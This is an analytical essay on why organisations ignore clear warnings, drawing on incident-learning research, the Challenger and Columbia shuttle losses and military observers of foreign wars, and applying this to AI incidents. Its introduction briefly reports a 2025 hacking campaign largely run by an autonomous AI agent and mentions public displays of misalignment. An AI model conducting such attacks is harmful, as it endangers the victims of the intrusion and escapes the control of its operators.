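# Why Institutions Fail to Act on Clear Warning Shots, and What That Implies for AI Incidents

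## What a warning shot is and what counts as acting on it

A warning shot is an event that reveals a larger future danger while there is still time to reduce it. The phrase comes from the naval practice of firing across a ship's bow to make it stop. People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use it for accidents, attacks and test results that might persuade governments and companies to act before something much worse happens. Armies, factories and regulators have dealt with such events for much longer.

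In February 2023 a drone attacked a Russian A-50, a long-range radar aircraft that helps direct the air war, on the ground at an airbase in Belarus. In March 2026 an Iranian strike destroyed its American counterpart, an E-3 Sentry parked in the open in Saudi Arabia. *Modern war and the systemic learning deficit in Western military institutions*, a study by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares the two attacks. The Russian air force had not imagined an attack at that base, while the American air force had had years of warning.

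Why do institutions so often carry on as before after a clear warning, and what is different when they do change? One AI case came in 2025, when Anthropic, an AI lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models), partly disrupted a hacking campaign in which an AI agent did most of the work by itself. An AI agent is a model that takes actions over many steps with tools such as code and network access. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong, lists the campaign among several AI-driven attacks. Some people in AI governance hope that a worse event will lead to rules that argument alone has not produced. Whether it would depends on how institutions respond to warnings, and other fields have a long record of such responses.

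### Harm, near misses and demonstrations

Writers on AI disagree about how bad an event must be to count as a warning shot. The EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a reference page on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) by making people more worried about future catastrophes. It calls lesser events "warning signs". A "fire alarm" is a warning sign after which everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, that a technology poses an existential risk. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, an essay on the same site, uses a lower threshold and counts any public display of misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) short of an existential disaster.

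Under the EA Forum's definition, an event is a warning shot only if concern rose and the risk fell. This makes warning shots helpful by definition and excludes events that everybody saw and nobody acted on, which are the ones that most need explaining. It seems better to leave the response out of the definition and assess it separately.

An incident is an event in which a system causes harm or behaves in a way its operators did not intend or allow. Most incidents do not reveal a wider problem. Some warning shots are not incidents, because the system did exactly what its operators wanted and the result was still alarming. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, thanks to luck or a late intervention.

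A warning can therefore reach people through harm, a near miss or a demonstration of what someone or something can do. Harm is the hardest to dismiss, but it means people have already been hurt, and it doesn't guarantee action. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* puts the extra deaths from COVID-19 at between 15 and 35 million. Societies have since invested surprisingly little in the available protection against the next pandemic, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, wastewater monitoring and cleaner indoor air.

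Near misses do less harm than accidents, and in principle people can learn as much from them. *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013) notes that similar failures precede both, and that only the defences and recovery measures at the end of the sequence determine which occurs. But one person may conclude from a near miss that it was close and something must change, while another concludes that nothing bad happened and the danger was exaggerated. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, another essay from the EA Forum, gives the example of people who take the Cold War's long list of nuclear close calls as proof that the system was safe, since no one has used a nuclear weapon on a city since 1945.

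A demonstration does not harm the observer and may not harm anyone. For instance, a researcher might show that AI tools greatly increase the number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen. Sceptics can always reply that the conditions were artificial.

The same event can belong to different categories for different observers. For Russia, the attack in Belarus was harm, though the extent of the damage was disputed. Jennings (2023) reported for the defence publisher Janes that the Belarusian opposition group BYPOL claimed critical damage to the aircraft. According to TWZ's *Ukraine Situation Report* (2023), the Belarusian leader Alexander Lukashenko admitted only superficial damage from a small drone. For the United States Air Force, the attack was a demonstration that a small drone could reach a parked radar aircraft far behind the front, so the extent of the damage hardly mattered.

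Vicarious learning is learning from what happened to another organisation. It spares the learner the harm, but the lesson may be hard to transfer. The Lowy Institute observes that a highly specific lesson is of little use in a new case, and a lesson general enough to fit every case can be too banal to help. An organisation that declines to learn from another's misfortune may be complacent, or it may have noticed a real difference between their situations.

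### Five steps from event to change

Between an event and a change in behaviour lie at least five steps:

1. *Notice.* News of the event reaches people who could use it.
2. *Interpret.* They work out what caused it and whether the same danger applies to them.
3. *Decide.* Somebody with authority and a budget chooses a response.
4. *Implement.* People buy the equipment, rewrite the procedure or retrain the staff.
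5. *Retain.* The change outlasts the attention that produced it.

The handbook that NATO (2022), the Western military alliance, issues to its staff has a similar sequence: observe, analyse, decide, implement and validate, share.

Suppose an organisation succeeds at each of the five steps 80% of the time, and success at one step does not affect its chances at the others. It would then complete all five, and so change, after only about 33% of warnings (0.8⁵). To change after half of warnings, it would need to succeed about 87% of the time at every step. Perfecting a single step would not help much. If the organisation noticed every warning but stayed at 80% on the other four steps, the 33% would rise to 41%.

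The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky applied this kind of multiplication to government programmes that need one approval after another. According to *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 2008), their model makes the success of any federal programme a paradox.

Figures from real workplaces are worse. Drupsteen and colleagues surveyed Dutch safety professionals and analysed 303 complete answers from seven sectors, including chemicals, construction and transport. The share who thought their organisation did each step well was 65% for investigating and analysing incidents, 60% for planning remedies, 51% for carrying them out and 38% for evaluating the results. The researchers multiplied the four figures, which gives 7.6%, and concluded that organisations use under 10% of their "learning potential". A slide presentation from the same year, *Learning from incidents* (Drupsteen,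 Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013), added an opening phase, acquiring information, at 75%, which lowered the product to 6%.

The percentages are shares of respondents, not the odds that a given incident will get through a stage. Multiplying them gives the share of organisations that do all four things well only if performance at each stage is independent of performance at the others. If the same organisations did well at every stage, the share would be 38%, the figure for the weakest stage. The survey suggests that performance is correlated across stages, since a single underlying factor accounted for 70% of the variation in the ratings. Part of that factor may be respondents who rate their employer well or badly on everything, but the true share is still probably well above 7.6%.

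The same doubt applies to the 33%. Steps share causes. For example, a director who does not read incident reports is unlikely to pay for remedies. If half of all organisations complete each step 95% of the time and the other half 65%, the average at each step is still 80%, but the average chance of completing the chain rises to 44%. The chance is 77% for the better half and 12% for the worse half.

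Success at one step can also make the next one harder. Drupsteen and colleagues describe a case in which nobody investigated a leak of lye from a supposedly empty tank. The company had just run a successful campaign to get staff to report more incidents, and it didn't have enough people to sort through the reports. The report of the leak also had an unclear title.

Organisations can also try again when a step fails. Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, relaxed the assumption of independence and was much more optimistic about implementation. This is because a second, equally good attempt at each step raises the chance of completing it from 80% to 96%, and the whole chain then succeeds about 82% of the time.

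So the 33% is an illustration, not an estimate. If each step succeeds 80% of the time and we don't know how failures at different steps are related, the true figure could be anywhere between 80%, if all the failures fall on the same warnings, and zero, if every warning fails at exactly one step. The arithmetic does show that an organisation can be competent at most of the steps and still not change. Another of the Dutch cases fits this pattern. Workers repaired the wrong pipe at the boundary between two plants. Somebody had worked out a solution after an earlier, similar mistake, but the company had not put it into practice. Drupsteen and colleagues blame too many planned actions, too little money and no order of priority.

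### Lessons identified and lessons learned

Military staffs distinguish a "lesson identified" from a "lesson learned", and the gap in the pipeline case lies between the two. In NATO's handbook, a lesson is identified once analysts have established the root cause of an observation, recommended a remedy and named the authority that should order it. It is learned only when somebody has carried out the remedy and, where necessary, checked that it worked.

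NATO's procedure also lets the responsible authority merely "note" a lesson identified instead of approving it, which would require the authority to commit resources. Staff share the noted lesson and archive it, and after that, people can retrieve it from the alliance's database only with help from the database's managers. NATO has long known that turning lessons identified into lessons learned is difficult. Its 2010 conference on the subject addressed that step as one of two major stumbling blocks, according to NATO's *Lessons Learned* page.

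Uptake is a lasting change in rules, spending, structure or practice that an institution makes because of a warning. A report shows only that somebody has interpreted the event, and a hearing shows only that legislators have noticed it. A bill proposes a decision that the legislature may never make. A law may go no further than the decision if no money or inspectors follow, and an emergency order that lapses after a year is not a lasting change. All of these can be real progress toward uptake, and some may be necessary for it, but they are not enough to count as uptake themselves.

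A written procedure can mislead in the same way. In a survey by Drupsteen and colleagues, an average of 85% of respondents said their organisation had formal arrangements for the steps of investigating incidents, while 65% thought it did this well. For evaluation, the figures were 53% and 38%. The researchers also studied three companies more closely and found no example of anyone evaluating whether a remedy had prevented further incidents.

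The claim that an organisation acted because of an incident needs evidence too. The organisation may announce a measure after the incident that it had already planned, or that a new law would have forced on it anyway.

### Judging neglect

An institution neglects a warning when it makes no lasting change even though it knew of the warning and acting on it was justified and possible. Neglect is hard to prove, though easy to allege.

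Hindsight can make a warning look clearer than it was at the time. Readers who know the outcome notice the memo that predicted the disaster and overlook the many memos from the same month that predicted other things. The best protection is evidence from before the event, including evidence about competing dangers. The Lowy Institute concluded that the US Air Force had years of warning, but it did so after the loss of the E-3, so its conclusion needs support from what officers and analysts were arguing beforehand.

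The other is selection. Suppose that an organisation receives 200 warnings, of which ten point to real dangers and 190 are false alarms. It acts on five of the ten and averts those disasters, but ignores the other five, and disasters follow. It also acts on ten of the false alarms. Historians then write about the five disasters and find an ignored warning in every one, because the averted disasters give them little to write about and the false alarms even less. The organisation caught half of the real dangers while acting on only 15 of the 200 warnings, but a reader of these histories would conclude that it never listens. Studies that choose their cases by the warning, regardless of what followed, avoid much of this problem, but they are rarer than histories of famous failures.

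The organisation may still have been wrong to ignore so many warnings. In this example one warning in twenty is real, so a response that reliably prevents the disaster is worthwhile whenever the disaster would cost more than twenty times as much as the response. Whether an organisation should have responded to a warning therefore depends on the odds and the stakes as they looked at the time, rather than on whether the warning came true.

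Four questions take these difficulties into account:

1. Did people with the power to act know of the warning?
2. Was a response available to them, in time and at a price they could pay?
3. Did the evidence of the time justify that response, given its cost and the other dangers competing for the same money and attention?
4. Did lasting change follow?

Neglect requires a yes to each of the first three questions and a no to the fourth. If the people in charge did not know, communication or intelligence failed. If they had no workable response, they were unlucky or unprepared. If the evidence was weak, they may have made a sensible decision that turned out badly.

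The fourth question often has a partial answer. Before the strike in Saudi Arabia, US forces had parked their E-3s on isolated taxiways around the airfield. Rogoway (2026), in *Images Show E-3 Sentry Totally Destroyed From Iranian Strike*, infers from satellite images that they did this to limit the damage from long-range weapons. The parking was a change, but they had not put the aircraft under hardened shelters. For recent events there may be no answer yet. An AI lab that tightens its rules in the month after an incident may keep them for years or loosen them before the next release, and it takes time to find out which.

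## Theories of why organisations discount evidence they can see

When an organisation knows of a warning and could respond but does not, its people may have misread the evidence, or they may have read it correctly and had reasons not to act. Clearer evidence helps people who misread the warning, but does little for those who would lose money by acting on it. They may also have been right to do nothing, and we need the other explanations only when they were wrong.

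### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Suppose a company puts the chance that some danger is serious at 5%. An event then occurs that had a probability of 0.6 if the danger is serious and 0.1 if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new figure:

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.03 / 0.125 = 0.24

The event was six times more likely if the danger was serious than if it was not. But a serious danger was so improbable beforehand that the event raises its probability only to 24%, so a false alarm is still more likely.

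Acting pays, on average, only when the probability exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avert. If the remedy costs $10 million and the loss is $100 million, this threshold is 10%, so the company was right to do nothing at 5% but should act at 24%. If the remedy costs $40 million, the threshold is 40%, and the company should still hold off after seeing the same event. A second, independent event of the same kind would raise the probability to 65% and justify the more expensive remedy too.

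So seeing a warning and doing nothing proves little by itself. But the company could also pay for a test before deciding whether to spend $40 million on the remedy. If it does nothing, its expected loss is $24 million. If a test settled the question, the company would buy the remedy only if the danger was real, at an average cost of $9.6 million, so the test is worth up to $14.4 million. An organisation with good reasons for ignoring a warning should therefore be willing to spend something to find out whether the danger is real. It should also grow more worried as warnings accumulate. Turning down cheap tests or becoming less worried as warnings repeat counts against this explanation.

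### Who pays and who reports

The calculation assumes that whoever decides bears both the cost and the loss. Suppose one division must pay the $10 million but would bear only $20 million of the $100 million loss. Its cost-to-loss ratio is 50%, so at a 24% probability of loss its managers do better to wait, even though the remedy would bring a net gain overall. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, makes the general point that what is good for one part of an organisation may not be good for another part or for the surrounding society.

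Even after a disaster, the owner of a hazard may not pay to remove it. In 1966 a colliery waste tip slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. The National Coal Board owned the remaining tips, but according to the University of Oxford, the government took £150,000 from the disaster fund to pay for their removal.

Interests also affect what people at the top hear. People risk blame and delay when they report a problem, and usually face no consequences if they leave it out. Argyris and Schön, in *What Is An Organization That It May Learn*, describe organisations whose members have learned to find scapegoats, disguise their intentions and avoid discussing certain issues.

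Even when news of a failure reaches people, they can draw opposite lessons from it. Levitt and March (1988) observe in *Organizational Learning* that advocates of a policy tend to take its failure as a sign that nobody pursued it vigorously enough, while opponents take the same failure as proof that the policy was wrong.

If organisations ignore warnings mainly out of self-interest, their response should change when someone else has to pay or becomes liable, even if the evidence stays the same. An organisation that ignores a warning when it would suffer the loss itself counts against this explanation. The theory that warnings are filtered before they reach senior people is easier to test, because it fails whenever senior people saw the full warning and did nothing.

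### Getting better at the wrong thing

People who want to respond may also look for the answer in the wrong place. Single-loop learning corrects errors within existing assumptions, while double-loop learning revises the assumptions, including the goals and standards an organisation uses to judge its performance. Single-loop learning is like a thermostat opening and closing a valve to keep a room at its setting, and double-loop learning is like changing the setting.

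Argyris and Schön give the example of a chemical firm that sets up a research division in order to grow. Some of the division's inventions would take the firm into consumer products, which it has no experience of selling, and its managers like their business to be predictable. Making the division more efficient makes the conflict worse, because every success brings more disruption. The managers have to see that growth and predictability are incompatible and work out how much of each they can have. If they fight it out instead, the faction that includes the chief executive wins. Argyris and Schön do not count that as learning, because neither side understands the conflict any better afterwards.

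On this view, warnings fail because of how people interpret them. People look for a fault they can correct within the current plan, find one and correct it. If so, organisations should act on warnings that fit their existing goals and stall on those that do not. A test should compare warnings that cost the same to act on, because changing goals usually costs more and threatens more people. Researchers also need to decide in advance which reforms count as double-loop, meaning that they change the goals themselves. Otherwise anybody can say that a failed reform did not go deep enough.

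March's explanation does not depend on conflict over goals. He uses "exploitation" to mean refining and using what an organisation already does, and "exploration" to mean searching for and trying something new. Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that learns from its results tends to drift towards it. This drift can end in a competency trap, where the organisation keeps getting better at a familiar practice until the practice no longer fits its circumstances. According to Levitt and March, good results with an inferior procedure lead people to practise it more, so they never get enough experience with the better one to make it worth using.

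For example, suppose an old procedure yields 60 units in skilled hands, a new one would yield 80, and beginners get half of what a procedure can yield. The first trial of the new procedure yields 40, so the organisation sensibly goes back to the old one. If the new procedure could yield 130, even the first trial would yield 65, and the organisation would have reason to switch. Levitt and March likewise expect the status quo to be unstable when the alternative is much better. The theory would therefore be less plausible if organisations kept a method after their own trials showed that a new one already worked better, or if those most practised at the old method switched as readily as beginners.

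March also simulated how an organisation's official beliefs and its members' beliefs shape each other. In the model, 50 people hold beliefs about a world with 30 unknown features. The organisation can improve its official beliefs only by copying members who know better, but those members are also adopting the official beliefs. Over 80 runs, the organisation ended up knowing most when it learned quickly from the people who knew better and they adopted its beliefs slowly. Nobody in the model observes the world directly, so we can't use it to work out how fast a real organisation should train its recruits. But it suggests why an organisation whose members all agree may be slow to correct a shared mistake.

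### Disasters that build up unnoticed

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the British sociologist Barry Turner examined the public inquiries into three disasters and found that the trouble had been accumulating for years. He called this the incubation period. It begins with ordinary beliefs about what is dangerous and ordinary precautions against it. Events that contradict those beliefs then accumulate without anyone connecting them, until some incident exposes them all at once. The disaster and the rescue follow, and an inquiry then leads people to revise their beliefs.

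*Barry Turner*, a retrospective on this work, sets out four reasons why people miss such events:

- They hold rigid beliefs, attend to a "decoy" problem that hides a larger one, or disregard complaints from outsiders.
- The information is scattered, noisy or hard to handle.
- The safety rules are out of date or unknown, so nobody notices the violations.
- People are reluctant to fear the worst, and play down a danger as it emerges.

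Most of these mechanisms act at the first step of the chain, before anyone with authority has recognised a warning. Turner was inclined to call an event an accident, not a disaster, if the only failure was a bad response to a recognised warning. His theory therefore explains why warnings go unrecognised better than it explains neglect, which requires that the people in charge knew. The two problems overlap when officials hear outsiders' complaints but do not accept that the hazard is real. Turner noted that powerful groups get to specify which hazards count.

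The theory would be wrong about a disaster if earlier records showed that managers had understood the danger correctly. It is harder to test the theory in general because, as the sociologist Charles Perrow objected, inquiries examine only the systems that failed. If healthy organisations have just as many unexplained oddities in their files, we learn little from finding a long incubation period before a disaster. In *Organisational Learning From Crisis*, Elliott uses British football to challenge Turner's last stage, in which beliefs change after an inquiry. Elliott argues that operating practices changed little after the disasters at Bolton in 1946, Ibrox in 1971, and Bradford and Heysel in 1985.

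### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed and let hot gas through. NASA had been finding O-ring damage for years. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against flying in the predicted cold.

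The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, attributed the failure to managers' interests and their filtering of information. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or ought to have known, that the joints were dangerous, yet they neither told senior shuttle officials nor moved quickly to reduce the risk.

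In *Theorizing disaster*, the American sociologist Vaughan (2004) recalls starting from much the same view. She wanted a case of misconduct, but when she closely studied the three most controversial apparent rule violations, she found that all three had followed NASA's rules. In 1985, for instance, managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters and then waived it before each of that year's remaining flights. To the commission, this looked like ignoring a ban. Inside NASA, a launch constraint meant that an item needed an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place and allowed an exception.

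Vaughan's alternative was the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated departures from a safety standard. The booster's designers had not expected the joint to seal poorly, so any erosion of the O-rings departed from the design. Engineers treated the first erosion they found as a sign of danger, but after analysing it they concluded that the joint could tolerate that much damage and approved the next flight. The shuttle came back safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis. From then on they compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted, so slightly worse erosion was only a small further step each time.

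The clearest missed chance came in January 1985, a year before the Challenger accident, when a shuttle stood on the pad through three nights of record cold. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers afterwards found that hot gas had eroded the main O-ring and reached the backup, which meant the joint had nearly failed. They realised they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but getting it remained a low priority because the backup ring was undamaged and such weather seemed unlikely to return.

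Some of this discounting may have been reasonable. Vaughan reports that over 700 of the shuttle's 60,000 parts carried the same official risk category as the boosters, so NASA could hardly stop flying for every one of them. The signals were also mixed, since damage on one flight would be followed by several flights without any. In the Bayesian example above, one event raises the probability of serious danger from 5% to 24%, and two flights without a repeat lower it to 6%.

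Later, though, joint damage became frequent, and people at NASA came to see it as routine. It should have worried them more, and the safe returns were only weak evidence that the joint was safe. If a dangerous joint has a one in ten chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, a safe return lowers the odds that the joint is dangerous by only a tenth, and it takes seven safe returns to halve them. Experiments on near misses test whether people give such evidence too much weight. NASA also did not do the research on cold that a reasonable sceptic would have wanted. In these two respects its disregard of the evidence was unreasonable, and normalisation explains both.

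The same pattern shaped the evening before the launch. For two and a half hours, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone. The Thiokol engineers wanted no launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, replied: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that evening they had to show that it was unsafe. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol was sure that cold made things worse, but he had no data to show by how much. Thiokol's managers then conferred off the line, voted without their engineers and withdrew the objection.

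Vaughan does not deny that money and deadlines mattered, but her account differs from the commission's on what people believed. A manager on the booster project told her that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on joints, because a booster whose parachute failed would sink, which was expensive. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said. His remark fits the explanation from self-interest about as well as it fits normalisation, and Turner might have called the parachutes a decoy.

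Managers under suspicion also had good reason to prefer the theory that they had made an honest mistake. Vaughan has better evidence in documents written before the accident, which show that the engineers who later opposed the launch had themselves rated the damage an acceptable risk. Boisjoly still objected to the conclusion, telling Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets."

Information was also filtered, but much of this required no dishonesty. Arguments that took a day to present at the lowest level of NASA's pre-flight review were cut to two pages and ten minutes by the top level, and the doubts were lost along the way. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Punishing liars would not have fixed it, because the top-level review would still have allowed only ten minutes for the arguments.

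### What had returned by the time of Columbia

In her 1996 book on Challenger, Vaughan concluded that replacing NASA's managers would not remove the causes of the disaster if those causes lay in the agency's budget, structure and habits. She also warned that budget pressure had already returned. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing.

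The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had come to accept foam strikes as it had accepted O-ring damage. The design did not allow for foam strikes, yet NASA treated them as a maintenance matter. Foam from the same part of the tank as the piece that struck Columbia had come off on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers classified the event as less serious than earlier cases and twice postponed the deadline for corrective action, the second time until after Columbia's final flight. NASA had never tested what such a piece would do to the front edge of a wing.

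Many of the problems the Rogers Commission had criticised had also returned. NASA was under schedule pressure and had again cut its safety staff to save money, and managers had gradually undone many of the reforms made after Challenger. When engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, managers cancelled the request and told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which the engineers could not do without the pictures.

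Some of the reforms NASA made after Challenger contributed to the Columbia accident. NASA had introduced a label for problems within its past experience so that unfamiliar ones would get more attention, and the foam ended up under that label. The number of changes also helped persuade people that the system was now safe. Of the five steps, NASA managed to decide and implement but failed to retain.

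The chapter of the Columbia report that draws the parallel is not independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory, because Vaughan largely wrote it, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). The 1996 warning is stronger evidence because it came before Columbia was lost, though a second loss was likely on almost any theory. If each flight carried a 1% risk, the chance of losing another shuttle in the 88 flights ending with Columbia's last was 59%.

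A better test is how NASA treated other faults in the same years. When it found wiring malfunctions, or cracks in a part whose failure could clearly destroy the vehicle, it stopped launching, sometimes for months. Managers who always put the schedule first would have kept flying. NASA stopped for problems that people had classed as dangerous but not for those they had classed as routine, as Vaughan's theory predicts.

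### Predictions that could separate the theories

Several of these explanations can be true of one organisation at the same time, as they probably were at NASA.

| Explanation | Step where it acts | Prediction that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable disregard | Decide | Concern rises as warnings repeat, and people pay for cheap tests |
| Interest | Decide | The response changes when the cost or liability moves, with the same evidence |
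| Filtering | Notice | People lower down know of the danger and those at the top do not |
| Single-loop learning | Interpret | Warnings that fit existing goals bring change, and equally cheap ones that challenge the goals do not |
| Competency trap | Decide | The most practised organisations are the slowest to switch, unless the new method is much better |
| Incubation | Notice | Files from before a disaster hold more misread events than the files of similar organisations that had none |
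| Normalisation of deviance | Interpret | Tolerance widens after each departure that ends safely, even when new people take over |

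## Case histories: American and European observers of foreign wars, 1854–1973

An army can learn what new weapons do by studying a foreign war, without losing its own soldiers to them. Many armies have sent officers to observe, and the officers' reports show what an army knew before its own next war. These reports make it easier to judge whether an army neglected a warning, because we don't have to guess from the outcome how clear the warning was beforehand.

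Sterling's *Other People's Wars* (2021) follows American officers' attempts to learn from four foreign wars: the Crimean War in the 1850s, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, the Spanish Civil War in the late 1930s, and the Arab-Israeli War of 1973. According to Yang's review, also titled *Other People's Wars*, Sterling, like NATO, counts a lesson as learned only when behaviour changes.

The choice of wars may bias the results. The first three came shortly before the American Civil War and the two world wars, which were bound to expose whatever the army had missed. Griffiths (2023), in *Bring back battlefield observers*, compares six American missions, including one that was not followed by a major war for decades. On that mission, in 1870, General Philip Sheridan went to watch the Franco-Prussian War with President Grant's permission but no instructions. He spent much of the trip sightseeing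 and published his full findings almost twenty years later, in a memoir. His mission was at least as bad a failure as the others, but it had no consequences that anyone noticed.

### The Crimean War, 1854–56

In April 1855 Jefferson Davis, the US Secretary of War, sent three officers to study the armies fighting in the Crimea, where Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire had invaded Russia. The United States had recently gained over a million square miles of territory, and its small army had to police the new frontier and prepare for a possible attack from the sea. The officers were Major Richard Delafield, a 57-year-old engineer who had never been in combat; Major Alfred Mordecai, an expert on weapons and ammunition; and Captain George McClellan, aged 28, who would later command the main Union army in the Civil War (Harden 2015, *The First United States Army Observers of Military Conflicts*).

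They travelled about 20,000 miles in 383 days and spent only 23 of those days in the Crimea. France would admit them only if they did not visit the Russian camps afterwards. They refused this condition and went to Russia, where the Tsar received them warmly but would not let them go to the front. They reached the Crimea on a British ship on 8 October 1855, a month after the Russian fortress of Sevastopol had fallen. *McClellan at Sebastopol* notes that McClellan therefore missed the siege, the main object of the trip. Their permits to see the French trenches lay in a post office for eleven days. Mordecai then caught dysentery, and they left soon afterwards.

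After returning home, Delafield, Mordecai and McClellan each wrote a separate report, mainly for his own branch of the army. Some of the topics on Davis's list concerned none of the three branches, so nobody covered them. McClellan finished in January 1857 and Mordecai in March 1858. Harden dates Delafield's report to November 1861, seven months into the Civil War, but the edition Harden cites is dated 1860. Mordecai described weapons in minute detail with almost no analysis. His half page on the Prussian general staff, which would soon plan victories over Austria and France, gave the number of its officers and bureaus but didn't explain how it worked.

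Delafield gave opinions more readily. He saw that the Minié rifle, which used a bullet that expanded to grip the grooves in the barrel, gave infantry "a greatly increased range, with precision of fire". But he dismissed a Prussian rifle that loaded from the rear and so could fire faster. He argued that soldiers already fired hundreds of rounds without hitting anything, and that faster fire would waste more. He thought an army needed "steadiness and aim at the object by the soldier". This was a reasonable argument about ammunition, but Harden thinks it also reflected a Napoleonic maxim, taught at West Point when Delafield ran it, that the more disciplined side wins.

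The army's equipment did improve. By the Civil War it had the Minié bullet and a light twelve-pounder cannon called the Napoleon, both of which did terrible damage. But Harden points out that the army was already using the bullet and developing the cannon before the three officers sailed. Their reports confirmed these choices and may have refined them.

Little else came of the mission at first. Frame (1983), in *The U.S. Military Commission to the Crimean War, 1855-1856*, concludes that the army incorporated little from the reports until well into the Civil War. Griffiths says new printings then became essential reference material. Ahrenholtz also connects the mission with the wartime reform of the Union Army's medical department, since McClellan had recommended the surgeon general who led the reform.

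One lesson that did win support was doubtful. According to Yang, Davis and some army leaders claimed that masonry fortifications had allowed Russia to repel the Allied assaults, and used this claim to justify building more. Sterling thinks they should have looked at how badly the Allies coordinated those assaults. In April 1862, Union rifled cannon broke open the brick walls of Fort Pulaski in Georgia in two days.

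Not all of this was neglect. As Griffiths observes, much of what the officers saw had no immediate use to an army fighting on the frontier. But Davis had asked for an account of how war was changing, and he never got one. Interpretation failed because each officer understood his own part and nobody put the parts together. Davis had also left office before two of the three reports were finished, so nobody was waiting to decide what to do about them.

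### The Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05: the American observers

After the First World War, writers trying to explain the slaughter in the trenches called the Russo-Japanese War an "unheeded warning signal", according to Greenwood (2020, *America's Future Commanders Observed the Russo-Japanese War*). Japan's attacks in that war had already produced heavy casualties. The military historian Rob Citino, writing for HistoryNet, describes how Japanese infantry charged the hills at Nanshan nine times in May 1904 against trenches, barbed wire and machine guns. Japan took the hills but lost nearly 5,000 men. In its first assault on the fortified harbour of Port Arthur that August, it suffered over 18,000 casualties in six days. By the time the Russians surrendered there the following January, Japan had lost 90,000 men to fighting and disease. At Mukden, in early 1905, 270,000 Japanese soldiers defeated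 330,000 Russians but suffered 75,000 casualties, more than a quarter of their force.

Yang says the US War Department sent eight observers to the Russo-Japanese War, divided between the two sides, while Griffiths counts twelve with the Japanese armies alone, five of whom saw combat. Their reports filled five volumes and 1,800 pages, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. One observer was Captain John Pershing, who later commanded the American forces in France in 1917 and 1918. *The consequences of World War Zero* (de Winter, 2020) quotes his judgement that in this new kind of warfare officers could no longer rush forward "waving their hats and yelling 'come on boys'".

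Instructors taught the reports' findings at the Army War College, and officers discussed them in professional journals. Griffiths rates the mission a success because it stimulated so much discussion, but he also quotes Greenwood's description of that discussion as nearly ten years of "intense but inconclusive debate". The army made no major change, which Griffiths attributes to the lack of clear conclusions, a tight budget and doubts about whether a war in Manchuria was relevant to how America would fight. *The Influence of the Russo-Japanese War on Medical and Engineer Operations* (Milloy, 2014) traces some effects in those two branches.

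Those doubts were sensible in 1906, when few Americans expected to send an army of millions to Europe, but much less so after 1914. For almost three years, American officers watched the First World War from the British, French and German sides, with better access than any earlier mission in Griffiths's comparison. An army with good reasons for discounting the first warning should have grown more worried and investigated more closely. Instead, the War Department initially gave its observers no clear guidance. They followed up whatever interested them and sent separate reports that nobody combined. When the United States entered the war in 1917, it had little time to use what they had found.

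The US Navy drew a firmer conclusion from less evidence. Yang reports that it took the war as proof of Alfred Thayer Mahan's theory that a navy wins by concentrating its largest warships. The Japanese had never let American naval officers near the waters off Port Arthur, so the officers relied on Japanese liaison staff and on other countries' attachés, officers posted to embassies to gather military information. Yang allows that the conclusion may have been correct. But the navy already believed it before the war, and second-hand accounts of a few battles could not have tested it very well.

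Pershing later called the experience in Manchuria "invaluable", and five other observers also served with distinction in the First World War. Several individuals therefore learned from the war in Manchuria and retained that knowledge for a decade, but their army changed little. The army had noticed the war and produced many interpretations of it, but failed at the decision stage because nobody with authority chose between them.

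### The same war in European eyes

Britain had more reason to pay attention. It was Japan's ally and might have had to join the war, and Boer farmers had recently embarrassed its army in South Africa. Philip Towle, in Lone and Towle's *Aspects of the Russo-Japanese War* (1998), writes that the British armed forces tried harder to learn from this war than from any other foreign campaign. They sent very senior officers, produced three official histories and printed a series of the observers' reports. The two most senior British officers with the Japanese, Sir Ian Hamilton and Sir William Nicholson, could not stand each other, and the officers who had learned Japanese resented them both.

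Towle shows how much the observers' opinions shaped their interpretation of what they saw. The cavalry on both sides of the Russo-Japanese War fought mostly on foot, with carbines. To a modern reader, this suggests that machine guns and barbed wire had made the mounted charge suicidal. Most military observers instead concluded that the cavalry was poor or the ground unsuitable. Either explanation could have been true of this war, and each allowed the cavalry at home to continue unchanged.

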